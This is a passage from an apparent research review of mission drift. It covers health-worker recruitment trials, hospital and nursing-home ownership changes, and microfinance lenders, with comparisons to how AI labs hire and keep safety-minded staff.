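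Local panels of five then chose two people for each health post. An applicant with no special strengths had a 9 percent chance of selection. Ranking in the top three on exam scores raised that chance by 15 to 19 percentage points, while ranking in the top three on prosociality raised it by only 3 to 7. In the career districts, panels gave prosociality a weight statistically indistinguishable from zero.

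Even so, the chosen recruits had the same average prosociality score in both groups, 2.55, and those from the career districts had better exam results. In a simulated lottery among the applicants, the typical score was 2.46 in the career districts and 2.54 in the others. So the panels closed a small gap, even though they were mostly looking for talent.

The career recruits then did much better work for the same pay. Over 18 months, they each made 94 more household visits than the other group's average of 319, and they organized nearly twice as many community meetings. The number of women giving birth in health centers rose by 30 percent relative to the other districts. The share of underweight children was about 5 percentage points lower, from a base of 21 percent. The estimate for underweight children is borderline significant on its own, but the improvement in an index of all the household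 health measures is significant at the 1 percent level.

Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that the career recruits focused on whatever their superiors counted and neglected everything else. Their visits were as long as the other recruits' visits, they saw women and children as often, and they made more follow-up calls. They also spent similar shares of a visit on softer tasks such as counseling. The recruits reported their own visits by text message, but clinic records and a household survey were consistent with those reports. These results are encouraging about effort on everyday tasks, but the trial did not test whether recruits would displease a superior to prevent harm.

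The ambitious recruits did not leave quickly either. About 82 percent of recruits in each group were still reporting visits after their compulsory first year. By 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for training toward a higher post, even though the prospect of a career had drawn people to the job.

There is still some doubt about what caused the gap in visits. The community recruits learned during training that the job was more of a career than they had expected from the poster, and disappointment could have made them work less. Ashraf and colleagues think this unlikely, because only 4 percent of that group dropped out during training and the gap did not fade over time, but they cannot rule it out. It is also unclear which quality made the career recruits better. The traits the researchers measured explain 44 percent of the gap, so a recruiter using the same tests could not select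 for whatever accounts for the rest.

The size of the effect suggests that recruitment can matter as much as incentives. Ashraf and colleagues compare their 30 percent increase in births at health centers with gains of 23 percent in Rwanda and 25 percent in Cambodia from paying clinics for performance. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, reports a different result from Sierra Leone. The trial tested recruitment, community monitoring and financial incentives among agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers. Monitoring and pay made a difference, but the paper reports "little movement" from recruitment. In some settings, then, changing how an employer treats its existing staff may do much more than changing who applies.

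### Sacrifice as a filter

Panels in Zambia barely screened for motives, yet they hired equally prosocial people in both groups. Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model of who applies. Talented people have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modest job must care a great deal about the work.

A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Three groups of equal size have outside offers worth 4, 8 and 12, with better offers for the more talented groups. Within each group, the satisfaction people would get from doing good is spread evenly from 0 to 7. People apply if the job's material value plus this satisfaction exceeds their outside offer. The table gives the applicants' average satisfaction.

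| Outside offer | Job worth 3 | Job worth 6 | Job worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | Nobody applies | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| All applicants | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

When the job's value rises from 3 to 6, the average applicant's motivation falls from 4.5 to 4.1, as charities fear. But an employer that hires only the most talented applicants now gets people who average 6.5, up from 6. It gains talent and loses no motivation, much as Zambia did. An employer that picked at random would see only the decline. Trials can therefore produce different results simply because one measures all applicants and another measures those a selective panel hired.

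At a value of 12, the job no longer filters applicants by motive, because nobody has to give anything up to take it. The most talented applicants average 3.5, like everyone else. Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold only where talent earns a smaller reward in the job than it would elsewhere, and they call this the most important of their three conditions. The other two are that people know the work has social value and that the panel can recognize ability.

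AI labs probably meet those two conditions but fail the most important one, because they pay about as well as any employer an engineer could choose. The best argument from these trials that generous rewards need not weaken a mission therefore applies poorly to AI labs. A lab could still learn something about the motives of an applicant who turned down more money at a rival, but not if it matches every competing offer. It would then have to test for motives directly, which the Zambian panels hardly needed to do.

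The filter's value also depends on the motive it selects for. In Zambia, people who cared about the community could be expected to want more home visits, but at an AI lab, commitment to the mission does not necessarily make someone cautious.

### Employers that advertise good works

Employers can also recruit on their purpose, and telling workers about an employer's good works can lower the pay they will accept. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited freelancers for short jobs, told some of them about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the pay each would accept. The jobs were real, so the workers had money at stake. According to Columbia Business School, the two marketplaces used were Elance, which served professionals such as designers and programmers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pennies.

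In the first experiment, the message reduced the pay workers asked for only slightly on average, but the best performers gave up the premium they would otherwise have wanted. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* reports that in the second, workers who received the message submitted bids 44 percent lower for the same job. The result for top performers is more useful to a lab because it suggests that purpose most strongly attracts the people rivals most want to hire.

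People may accept lower pay from a responsible firm for reasons other than caring about its cause. Columbia Business School's account suggests that workers see such a firm as more trustworthy and expect it to treat them better. A freelancer could sensibly lower a bid for that reason, since a dishonest client might not pay. A lab that recruits on its good name could likewise attract people who want a decent employer but have no particular views about AI risk. They may be excellent colleagues, but they would not necessarily delay a launch over safety concerns.

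An employer's social purpose may also affect how people work once they are hired. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about the employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, and that prosocial workers responded most. Workers who offer to do extra work are doing a visible favor for an employer they admire, so the result is weak evidence about effort that nobody sees.

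A message about good works could conceivably make people do worse work when no one is watching. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. If this happened at AI labs, employees who constantly hear that they are making the world safer might be slightly more willing to skip rerunning a safety test that probably worked. A professional who has spent years on safety may react quite differently.

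In all of these studies, a message produced the effect, and a company can easily keep sending a message after its conduct has changed. Applicants can judge a lab's published mission far more easily than whether it delays risky releases, so a lab could keep its recruiting advantage for some time after it had stopped deserving it. Deserranno's Ugandan applicants were harder to persuade because they used earnings as evidence of what the job was like.

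### Pay, shares and seniority

The better-paid Mexican job paid about $6,000 a year, a tiny fraction of an AI lab engineer's salary. At that level, a third more pay can determine whether a family covers its basic expenses, which matters to prosocial people too. For someone who is already rich by most standards, the same percentage increase might change very little, or it might appeal mainly to people who want to be richer still. The trials can't show which guess is right, because nobody in them was offered a salary close to a lab's.

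None of the jobs in these experiments came with shares. Shares attract people who expect a company to grow, and then tie their wealth to its growth once they join. The Zambian trial could isolate the effect of recruitment because the government gave everyone the same prospects once they were hired. A lab cannot easily equalize stock it has already granted, so a randomized trial of equity offers would mix the effect of attracting different people with the effect of giving them a stake in commercial success.

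The recruits were also junior. They visited households, reported on local needs or completed tasks for a client, and none of them decided when an organization would release a product or whom it would promote. A few senior people can influence safety decisions far out of proportion to their number, as the theory's example of an invented lab illustrated. Employers fill senior posts through promotion, personal contacts and long negotiation, so an experiment with recruitment posters would be hard to run even if a lab were willing.

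The experiments also cover short periods. The main performance data from Zambia cover 18 months, Ashraf and colleagues cite Ugandan drop-out figures over two years, and the online jobs were brief. Recruits in these trials did not go on to choose the next recruits, which is how a change in hiring could compound over several years of rapid growth. A lab that hired slightly less cautious people in one year might hire much less cautious people five years later, or its managers might notice and correct the trend. An experiment that follows a single group of recruits would not show either outcome.

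The employers also did not have to compete with each other for recruits. Zambia hired health assistants only from the community where they would serve, so hiring a good recruit in one place did not take one away from another. AI labs recruit from the same small group of specialists. If one lab becomes more appealing to cautious researchers, some of them will come from rivals, and the industry as a whole may be no more careful than before. Dal Bó and colleagues make the related point that the benefit of a raise probably shrinks once other employers respond with their own.

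## Hospitals and nursing homes before and after a change of ownership

Recruitment experiments change how an employer advertises a job, but not who owns the employer. In health care, ownership often changes. Private investors alone have bought hundreds of American hospitals and nursing homes and thousands of doctors' practices. The government pays for much of the care they provide, so it has records of how many people they employ, which patients they treat and how many of those patients die.

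### Why a simple before-and-after comparison misleads

Economists can estimate the effect of a hospital takeover by comparing the change in death rates there with the change at similar hospitals that kept their owners, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that 12 percent of heart attack patients die at a hospital in the year before a takeover and 11 percent in the year after. If the rate at the similar hospitals fell from 12 to 9 percent over the same period, because treatment was improving everywhere, the hospital with the new owner did 2 percentage points worse than expected. The method assumes that death rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the takeover. Researchers can check whether the rates moved in parallel beforehand, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterward if the hospital had kept its owner.

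The assumption is risky because hospitals that change hands are unusual. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, note that nonprofit hospitals often become for-profit after years of weak finances, as a last resort before closing. Such a hospital might have got worse under any owner. Private equity firms, by contrast, are more likely to buy financially healthy hospitals, which can carry more debt, according to Miller in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* points out that nursing homes that switch from for-profit to nonprofit status generally improve both before and after the switch, so the new status cannot explain all of the improvement.

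The studies also cover three different events.

| Event | Usual owner before | Owner or operator after | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | A nonprofit | A for-profit company | Owners may take the profits |
| Privatization | State or local government | A nonprofit or a for-profit company | Politicians give up daily control |
| Private equity purchase | Often another for-profit owner | An investment fund | Pressure for profit becomes stronger and more short-term |

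A private equity firm buys companies with investors' money and borrowed money, hoping to sell them at a profit within three to seven years. The acquired company usually has to repay the debt. The three events can overlap. Private equity funds financed a fifth of the conversions that Herpfer and colleagues studied, and governments had owned about a quarter of the converting hospitals.

### From nonprofit to for-profit

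The most reassuring study of conversions, by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014), compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*). It covered the two years before and the two years after each conversion. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percent at the converting hospitals and 0.4 percent at the others. Death rates, adherence to recommended treatment and the share of poor or minority patients did not change meaningfully. Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that focusing on for-profit or nonprofit status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

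The data came from Medicare, the government insurance program mainly for people over 65. A hospital could treat its Medicare patients as well as before while doing less for uninsured people. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status* quotes the researchers' warning that they could not rule out a fall in charity care. Studies of conversions in the 1990s had generally found higher margins and higher death rates. Hospitals may have become more careful since then because the government began publishing quality scores, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference in findings.

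Herpfer and colleagues looked more closely at services that lose money. They followed 5,064 hospitals that were nonprofit or public at the start, 509 of which became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. To separate the effects of conversion from those of a hospital's existing troubles, they used differences in state law. Some states made conversions harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval, and hospitals in those states converted less often. The laws served as an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence on ownership that was unrelated to any one hospital's troubles. This method works only if the laws affected care solely by preventing conversions. They found no link between the laws and state economies or earlier waves of conversions, which makes that assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

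They estimate that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, which pays hospitals poorly. These hospitals cut social work and intensive care beds for trauma and psychiatric patients, and they performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Payroll costs and patient satisfaction both fell. Overall profitability did not improve, because the hospitals paid more tax and received less public support. This conflicts with the 2014 result on margins. The findings on care conflict less, because a hospital can close psychiatric beds without giving its heart patients worse care.

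Converted hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees. This is rare direct evidence that who runs an organization changes after it becomes for-profit, though it does not show that the new directors caused the cuts. Herpfer and colleagues emphasize the tax code as another cause. American nonprofit hospitals must provide certain community services to keep their federal tax exemption, and these were the services that converted hospitals reduced after giving it up. Nonprofit hospitals may therefore have run busy emergency rooms partly to keep the exemption, regardless of what their staff believed.

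### From public to private control

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares 258 hospitals that state and local governments handed to private operators between 2000 and 2018 with 802 public hospitals that did not change hands. Before the change, the typical privatized hospital was running losses of about 4 percent of revenue and employed fewer people per patient than the comparison hospitals.

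The new operators cut staff further, by 8 percent relative to the number of patients. Nurses made up 26 percent of the workforce, and their numbers per patient did not fall detectably. More than 90 percent of the reduction came from a mixed group that included technicians, accountants and administrators. The hospitals employed few doctors directly, and that number fell by 30 percent. Pay per employee did not change significantly, and the hospitals did not hire contractors to replace the people they lost. In total, the average hospital cut about 70 full-time posts, or 13.5 percent, within five years. It would have needed to make a little under half of those cuts anyway, because it was treating fewer patients.

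Revenue per patient rose by about 6 percent, enough on its own to turn the typical loss into a small surplus. The hospitals achieved this partly by reducing the share of their patients on Medicaid. Total admissions fell by 8.4 percent, but Medicaid admissions fell by almost 15 percent. The drop in Medicaid admissions came within a year of the handover and lasted for at least the five years that Duggan and colleagues tracked.

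In a later version of the paper, Duggan and colleagues also report higher death rates among patients aged 65 and over, and among people aged 55 to 64, particularly in poorer areas. They estimate that the 258 privatizations led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 per additional death.

Only 28 percent of the operators were for-profit. The estimates suggest that they cut staff less than the nonprofit operators did, the opposite of what we would expect if the profit motive drove the cuts. They also increased total admissions, while nonprofit operators reduced them. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the two groups confidently. Still, a nonprofit that takes over a hospital with a deficit also has to close that deficit, and it can do so by cutting staff even though it pays no dividends.

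Most evidence from other countries suggests that privatization is worse for patients. A review of 13 studies from high-income countries, led by Benjamin Goodair at Oxford, concluded that hospital privatization may lower costs "at expense of quality of care", according to Medical Xpress (2024). But new owners can bring useful investment. In Germany, *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* reports that heart attack deaths fell by 1.24 percentage points from 12.8 percent after acquisitions. The acquired hospitals became more likely to run a catheterization laboratory, where doctors open blocked heart arteries. They also had more nurses per patient for about two years, but staffing then returned to its earlier level.

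### When a neighboring hospital changes hands

A takeover can change how other hospitals behave, even when their ownership stays the same. Herpfer and colleagues found that after a conversion, nearby nonprofit hospitals had more emergency patients and higher emergency costs. In effect, the nonprofits took on unprofitable work that the converted hospital had dropped. This was good for patients but left the nonprofits with less money for everything else.

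Other hospitals did not always take the Medicaid patients that a privatized hospital stopped admitting. In the more concentrated half of local markets, where a few hospitals treat most patients, Duggan and colleagues found that total Medicaid admissions fell by 12 percent after a privatization. The privatized hospital's own cuts would account for a fall of only about 7.3 percent, so its competitors must have turned away Medicaid patients too. The same happened in poorer areas, while in richer ones other hospitals appear to have admitted enough Medicaid patients to offset the cuts. In states with weak unions, competing hospitals also seem to have cut staff after a nearby privatization.

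A hospital can thus behave more commercially without a change in its owner or stated mission. Herpfer and colleagues argue that competition forces nonprofits to pursue profitable opportunities. They cite earlier research in which private nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded similarly to such opportunities. This complicates the study of mission drift, because a gap between nonprofit and for-profit conduct can close when either type of hospital changes. If every nonprofit in a city copied its for-profit rival, a comparison between them would find no effect of ownership.

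### Private equity in hospitals and nursing homes

The best-known hospital study was published in 2023 by Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song. According to Harvard Medical School, it found that complications acquired during a hospital stay, such as falls and infections, rose by 25 percent after private equity firms bought hospitals. These complications are a fairly good measure of careless or overstretched care because patients did not arrive with them.

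A 2025 follow-up on staffing compared 49 acquired hospitals with 293 similar ones, using more than 7 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. Miller reports that emergency deaths rose by 7 per 10,000 visits after a purchase, or 13 percent. Relative to the other hospitals, the acquired ones cut salary spending by 18 percent in emergency departments and 16 percent in intensive care. Across the whole hospital, full-time employees fell by 11.6 percent and salary spending by 16.6 percent, so average spending per remaining employee must have fallen by nearly 6 percent. Lower pay or a shift toward junior or less qualified staff could explain that drop.

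The researchers think the staffing cuts probably caused the deaths. The emergency department results support this explanation, but the intensive care results fit it less well. Intensive care units cut salaries by almost as much, but Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* notes that their death rates did not differ significantly from those of other hospitals. One possible reason is that the acquired hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, especially the sickest. If so, some of the harm may have occurred at other hospitals, or the transfers may have protected patients whom a smaller staff could no longer look after.

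Results also vary by illness and setting. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found lower mortality among heart attack patients after private equity purchases. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and slightly fewer emergency visits. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) reports a 12 percent fall in the acquired hospitals' share of Medicaid births, similar to what happened after privatizations.

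Nursing homes provide the most useful test of the profit motive. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients and 1,674 homes that private equity firms had bought. They left out nonprofit homes, so they compared private equity with other for-profit owners.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that private equity ownership raised the death rate during a nursing home stay or within 90 days by about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent of the average. Without correcting for changes in who was admitted, the increase after a purchase was 0.3 percentage points, about 2 percent of the average. The acquired homes had begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used how far patients lived from the nursing homes. People tend to choose a nearby home, and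 living closer to one owned by private equity should have nothing to do with how ill they are. The researchers put the total at about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

Nursing assistants, who help residents wash, move and use the toilet, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient after a purchase. The number of registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, went up. Deaths rose proportionally more among lower-risk patients than among the sickest, which makes sense if the sickest depend more on the registered nurses. But a 3 percent cut in assistants' hours seems too small to cause an 11 percent rise in deaths by itself. The homes also extended very short stays, which brought in money because Medicare pays the full cost, though only for the first 20 days. The longer stays put fairly healthy people at risk of infections and falls.

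### Who arrives and who leaves

The hospitals in these studies mostly shrank, unlike AI labs, but doctors' practices tend to grow after a private equity firm buys them. The firm typically buys 60 to 80 percent of a practice and pays its doctor-owners a lump sum, and they then work for a salary. Younger doctors may lose the chance to become owners. Both groups therefore face new incentives, even if no one leaves.

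In *Workforce Composition In Private Equity–Acquired Versus Non–Private Equity–Acquired Physician Practices*, Bruch, Foot and colleagues compared 213 acquired practices with 995 independent ones in dermatology, ophthalmology and gastroenterology. Between 2014 and 2019, 1.75 clinicians arrived at acquired practices for every one who left, compared with 1.37 at independent practices. For advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who cost less to employ than doctors, the ratios were 2.51 and 1.66.

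The counts behind the ratio show that both departures and arrivals were higher at acquired practices. Departures equaled 31 percent of the clinicians who had been there in 2014, compared with 25 percent at independent practices. The gap in arrivals was larger, at 44 percent of the 2019 workforce at acquired practices and 31 percent at independent ones. Hiring therefore changed these workforces more than departures did, much as in the hypothetical lab that grew from 500 to 4,000 people.

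The ratios make the shift toward cheaper staff look larger than it was. Advanced practice providers went from 13 to 21 percent of clinicians at acquired practices and from 16 to 21 percent at independent ones, so the two groups ended with almost the same mix. Bruch and colleagues did find that acquired practices added these providers significantly faster after the purchase, with no significant change in the number of doctors, but they do not claim that the purchases caused the changes. The ratios cover 2014 to 2019, and the purchases took place between 2016 and 2018, so some of the hiring happened before the change of owner. Private equity firms may also have picked practices that were ready to expand.

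More recent studies report the same combination of growth and turnover. Medical Economics (2025) describes a study of eye practices in which the number of employed clinicians rose by 46.8 percent after acquisition. Doctors' turnover rose by 13 percentage points relative to other practices, an increase of 265 percent, which implies a starting rate of about 5 percent. In primary care, Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that acquired practices gained 12 percent more clinicians than similar ones, and that the extra departures were among advanced practice providers. The people who left were therefore not always senior doctors who remembered how things used to be.

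None of these studies recorded what the newcomers cared about. A young dermatologist who joins a chain may be just as devoted to patients as the partner who sold the practice. The nearest evidence on attitudes comes from *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, which compares nurses at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. At the for-profits, 71 percent said that staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 percent at the nonprofits, and 53 percent were burned out, compared with 44 percent. Nurses at for-profit hospitals were also more likely to doubt that management would resolve safety concerns. This matters for safety culture because people who expect no response have little reason to speak up. But the comparison covers only one point in time, so it cannot establish that for-profit ownership caused the doubt.

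### Motives and pay in Ethiopia

To learn whether nonprofits employ people with different motives, researchers have to measure those motives, preferably before the job begins. In *Intrinsic motivations and the non-profit health sector*, Serra, Serneels and Barr (2010) used a 2004 survey to measure the motives of 309 nursing and medical students in Ethiopia near the end of their training. Three years later, they traced most of the students to their jobs.

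Researchers measured students' motives in two ways. Students ranked eight features of a job, one of which was the opportunity to help the poor. They also played a game in which they received money from a stranger and decided how much to pass on to someone else, somewhat as health workers pass on resources entrusted to them. Students who ranked helping the poor first were 12 percentage points more likely to end up at a nonprofit. Those who were generous in the game were also more likely to, but by a smaller margin. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so a recruiter who tested for one would learn very little about the other.

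Because the survey came first, the nonprofit employers could not have created these motives, but the workers' training might have. Graduates of colleges run by nonprofits were far more likely to work for nonprofits, and once Serra and colleagues controlled for this, the link between motives and working for a nonprofit shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Altruistic students may have chosen those colleges (sorting), or the colleges may have made students more altruistic (socialization), and the data do not show which. Employers may also have treated the diploma as a sign of commitment.

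Nonprofit employees who had put helping the poor first earned roughly 35 to 40 percent less per hour than those who had not, after allowing for factors such as profession and age. This fits Besley and Ghatak's prediction that an employer can pay less to workers who share its mission. But only about 32 people in the analysis worked for nonprofits, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

If people do accept lower pay to work at a nonprofit, one that becomes for-profit should have to raise pay or lose some of its most committed staff. The hospital studies show little sign of higher pay. Salary spending fell after private equity purchases, and pay per employee did not change significantly after privatizations. But this is a weak test, because American public hospitals already paid about as much as private ones, so their staff may not have been accepting lower pay.

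### Fewer staff, different motives or new orders

A takeover could harm patients because fewer people are at work, because those people care less, or because managers give them different instructions. The evidence is strongest for different instructions. Managers decide which beds to close, how actively to seek Medicaid patients and when to send a nursing home resident home, and all of these decisions changed after takeovers. The timing also supports this explanation, since privatized hospitals were admitting fewer Medicaid patients within a year, whereas even doctors' practices, where staff changed quickly, took five years to lose about a third of their clinicians. But these instructions mostly affected who received care and for how long, and it is harder to show that they made the care itself more dangerous.

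Staffing cuts are a plausible cause of the emergency deaths. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, the 2025 study concludes only that reduced capacity "may explain" the harm. Deaths rose after privatizations even though the number of nurses per patient held roughly steady, so nursing cuts cannot fully explain the harm everywhere. The cause may instead be the loss of other staff, the closure of services or something nobody measured.

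The evidence that motives changed is mostly indirect, because no study in this group measured the motives of the same workforce before and after a sale. Turnover rose at acquired practices, business graduates replaced doctors on boards, and the Ethiopian students sorted themselves partly by their values. The nursing home results suggest that serious harm can occur without a loss of nonprofit idealism, because those homes had profit-seeking owners all along. Motives within the homes may still have changed, since assistants who lose colleagues and see quality ratings fall may well stop making an extra effort.

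Most of these studies cannot separate the three explanations, because they rely on staff counts, payroll totals and insurance claims. A Medicare claim for a patient's fall doesn't show whether the nurse had too many beds to cover, no longer cared, or was following a new rule about how often to check the ward. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow individual nurses through a sale, ideally at hospitals where staffing levels stayed the same, and ask what their managers had told them to do.

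## Statistical studies of microfinance lenders and their loan officers

Microfinance began in the 1970s with charities that used donations to make small loans to people whom banks turned away. Some of the largest lenders have since become regulated banks with shareholders. *The Growth and Commercial Evolution of Microfinance* (2020) treats these conversions as the last of four phases. In the first three, lenders found a profitable way to work, built supporting institutions and gained access to international investors.

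In microfinance, the same loan officer usually finds a client, judges whether the client can repay and chases late payments. Economists can therefore look for drift in the choices of a lender's staff as well as in its accounts. Staff choices are harder to study in hospitals, whose records rarely connect a decision to the employee who made it.

### Loan size as a sign of drift

Donors and investors use a microfinance lender's average loan size to judge whom it serves, because poorer people generally take smaller loans and lenders seldom know exactly how much their clients earn. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) counts any increase in the average as drift, even when it rises because existing clients have become better off and can borrow more.

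Defining mission drift as a rise in average loan size treats two different events as the same. Suppose a lender has 100 poor clients who each borrow $100. If they all do well and borrow $150 the next year, the average rises by half and the lender has done what it was set up to do. If the lender instead replaces 20 of them with shopkeepers who borrow $350 each, the average also rises to $150, but 20 poor families have lost their credit. A lender might also take on shopkeepers while keeping its poor clients, and use the profit from the larger loans to subsidize the small ones. Armendáriz and Szafarz do not count larger repeat loans or this kind of cross-subsidy as drift.

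Average loan size can also hide drift. Lenders keep first loans small until a client has a record of repaying, as CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains, so the size of a first loan reflects the lender's caution more than the client's poverty. A lender with 100 clients at $150 that adds 44 new clients at $50 will see its average fall to about $119, even if the new clients are better off than the existing ones. Such growth was normal in Mersland and Strøm's data, where the number of borrowers rose by 44 percent a year.

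Lenders can measure poverty more directly by asking a few simple questions. *Poverty Scorecards* (2006) tested such a questionnaire at a lender in Bosnia-Herzegovina and found that the score tracked poverty more closely than loan size did. But few lenders have scorecard data going back many years, so most statistical evidence on drift still relies on loan size.

### Profit, costs and the poorest clients

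*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) examined 124 lenders in 49 countries. Many had high repayment rates, but relatively few made a profit. Some earned profits while serving the poor, but there was a trade-off between profit and serving the very poorest. Charging very high fees did not guarantee a profit. In a later analysis, the same researchers found that the lenders focused on the poorest customers and women charged the highest fees in the sample. These lenders also had particularly high costs, partly because each transaction was so small.

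The arithmetic behind the trade-off is simple. A loan officer's visits cost about the same for a small loan as for a large one. If we leave out savings deposits and the risk of default, Mersland and Strøm's model of a lender reduces to

average loan = (profit per client + running cost per client) / interest margin,

where the margin is the gap between the interest rate that clients pay and the rate at which the lender gets its money. With a margin of 25 percent and costs of $50 per client, a lender breaks even on an average loan of $200. If its owners want $25 of profit per client, the average has to rise to $300. But if the lender also halves its costs to $25, it can earn the same $25 on a $200 loan. Commercial pressure can therefore push a lender toward richer clients or toward cheaper ways of working, and the formula doesn't say which will win.

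Mersland and Strøm looked for mission drift in rating agency data on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. After adjustment for purchasing power, the mean loan was about $747 and the median $332. The average loan was 2.2 percent smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per person in developing countries had almost doubled. Lenders also made more group loans, which are guaranteed by borrowers' neighbors rather than by collateral, and did not shift toward cities. The only indicator that got worse was the share of lenders with a policy of favoring women, which fell by 35 percent after 2001. Mersland and Strøm conclude that the industry as a whole did not drift.

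Their results for individual lenders are less comforting. In one version of the analysis, an extra $10 of profit per client was associated with an average loan about $30 larger, and an extra $10 of cost with one about $39 larger. The link with cost held up in every version, but the link with profit was weaker and was not statistically significant when they compared year-to-year changes. Only in that comparison did lenders' average loans rise slightly as the lenders aged, as the drift hypothesis predicts.

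A flat industry average can also hide changes at particular lenders. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that the average may have stayed low because lenders with smaller loans entered the data later. The sample also includes only lenders that sought a rating, most of which were looking for outside money.

Epstein and Yuthas (2010), in *Mission impossible*, are much more pessimistic. Drawing on field experience and earlier literature, they blame drift on commercialization and on conversions meant to improve ratings and achieve scale, and they say that economic realities make it "almost impossible to stay on mission". The cross-country data do not support so strong a claim. They suggest that inefficient lenders are at greater risk of drift than profitable ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that commercial discipline is the main threat.

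### When a charity becomes a bank

Conversions provide a sharper test, because researchers can compare the same lender before and after it acquires shareholders. In *From NGOs to banks*, D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016) followed 66 lenders that converted, using data from 1993 to 2011. They fitted a statistical model to the years before conversion, controlling for each lender's size and age and for national income. They then compared the actual figures after conversion with what the model predicted would have happened without it.

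Credit became cheaper for borrowers, with interest and fees falling from 39.5 to 33.6 percent of the loan portfolio. D'Espallier and colleagues attribute 3.9 points of that drop to the conversion. Running costs fell from 31.1 to 21.8 percent of the portfolio, but they attribute only 1.1 points of that drop to the conversion. The lenders could also accept savings, which charities usually aren't allowed to do, and the average number of depositors rose from 8,241 to 53,117. A safe place to save is useful to poor people, but measures based on loan size don't capture this benefit.

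The average loan rose from $566 before conversion to $1,368 afterward, with a jump in the year of conversion and the next year. This is a before-and-after comparison that does not use the prediction method, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. The larger loans also cast doubt on the gains in efficiency. Multiplying the cost ratios by the average loans gives a running cost of about $176 per client before conversion and $298 after. This rough calculation suggests that the lenders spread their costs over larger loans and did not become cheaper to run per client.

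D'Espallier and colleagues had no control group, and a charity that chooses to become a bank may already have been planning to make larger loans. They cite two studies that did have comparison groups: Frank (2008), which matched 25 converted lenders with 25 others, and Chahine and Tannir (2010), which matched 68 with 68. Both found that converted lenders made larger loans, and Frank also found a drop in the proportion of women. These findings are compatible with the flat industry average because converted lenders are a small minority. It is unclear whether the converted lenders abandoned poor clients, added richer ones or lent more to the same people, and D'Espallier and colleagues say they cannot rule out drift.

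Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender that also began as a charity, became the best-known example of what investors could gain. According to Mersland and Strøm, its initial public offering in 2007 made "a handful of people" a fortune of $450 million. The offering showed the owners of other lenders how large the reward could be, though it is not evidence about whom the bank lent to. Such rewards may be slow to arrive. D'Espallier and colleagues found that returns on shareholders' money fell below the predicted level for about five years after a conversion and then rose well above it, although most of their alternative models did not confirm a gain over the whole period.

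### Officers who change and officers who leave

Drift could also happen within one loan officer's career. An officer may take on fewer vulnerable clients with each year of experience, a possibility that Beisland, D'Espallier and Mersland (2019) call "personal mission drift". The equivalent at an AI lab would be a safety engineer who raises fewer concerns after five years than after one.

If loan officers serve fewer vulnerable clients as they gain experience, there could be several causes. An officer may have absorbed the values of a more commercial employer, or simply learned which clients bring in a bonus. The lender may assign its largest loans to its most experienced officers. Or the officer may have kept the same clients for years, some of whom may no longer be poor. Repeat clients also take less work than new ones, so an officer with a full list of them has little reason to look for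 others.

A lender's workforce may also change because some officers leave, even if no individual officer changes. Doering and Wry (2022), in *Challenges of Supporting Necessity Entrepreneurs*, studied a microfinance bank in Latin America and found that loan officers were more likely to quit when their work involved more poor clients. The effect was strongest where the job required intensive fieldwork in poor areas. Doering and Wry argue that officers at commercial lenders are unlikely to be strongly committed to reducing poverty and may find this work exhausting.

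Departures of this kind can look exactly like personal drift. Suppose 100 new officers have client lists that are 60 percent poor and another 100 have lists that are 20 percent poor, for an average of 40 percent. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second quit, the average among those who remain is about 34 percent. A researcher who compared veterans with newcomers would conclude that experience had made officers less interested in the poor, although everyone who stayed had the same clients as before.

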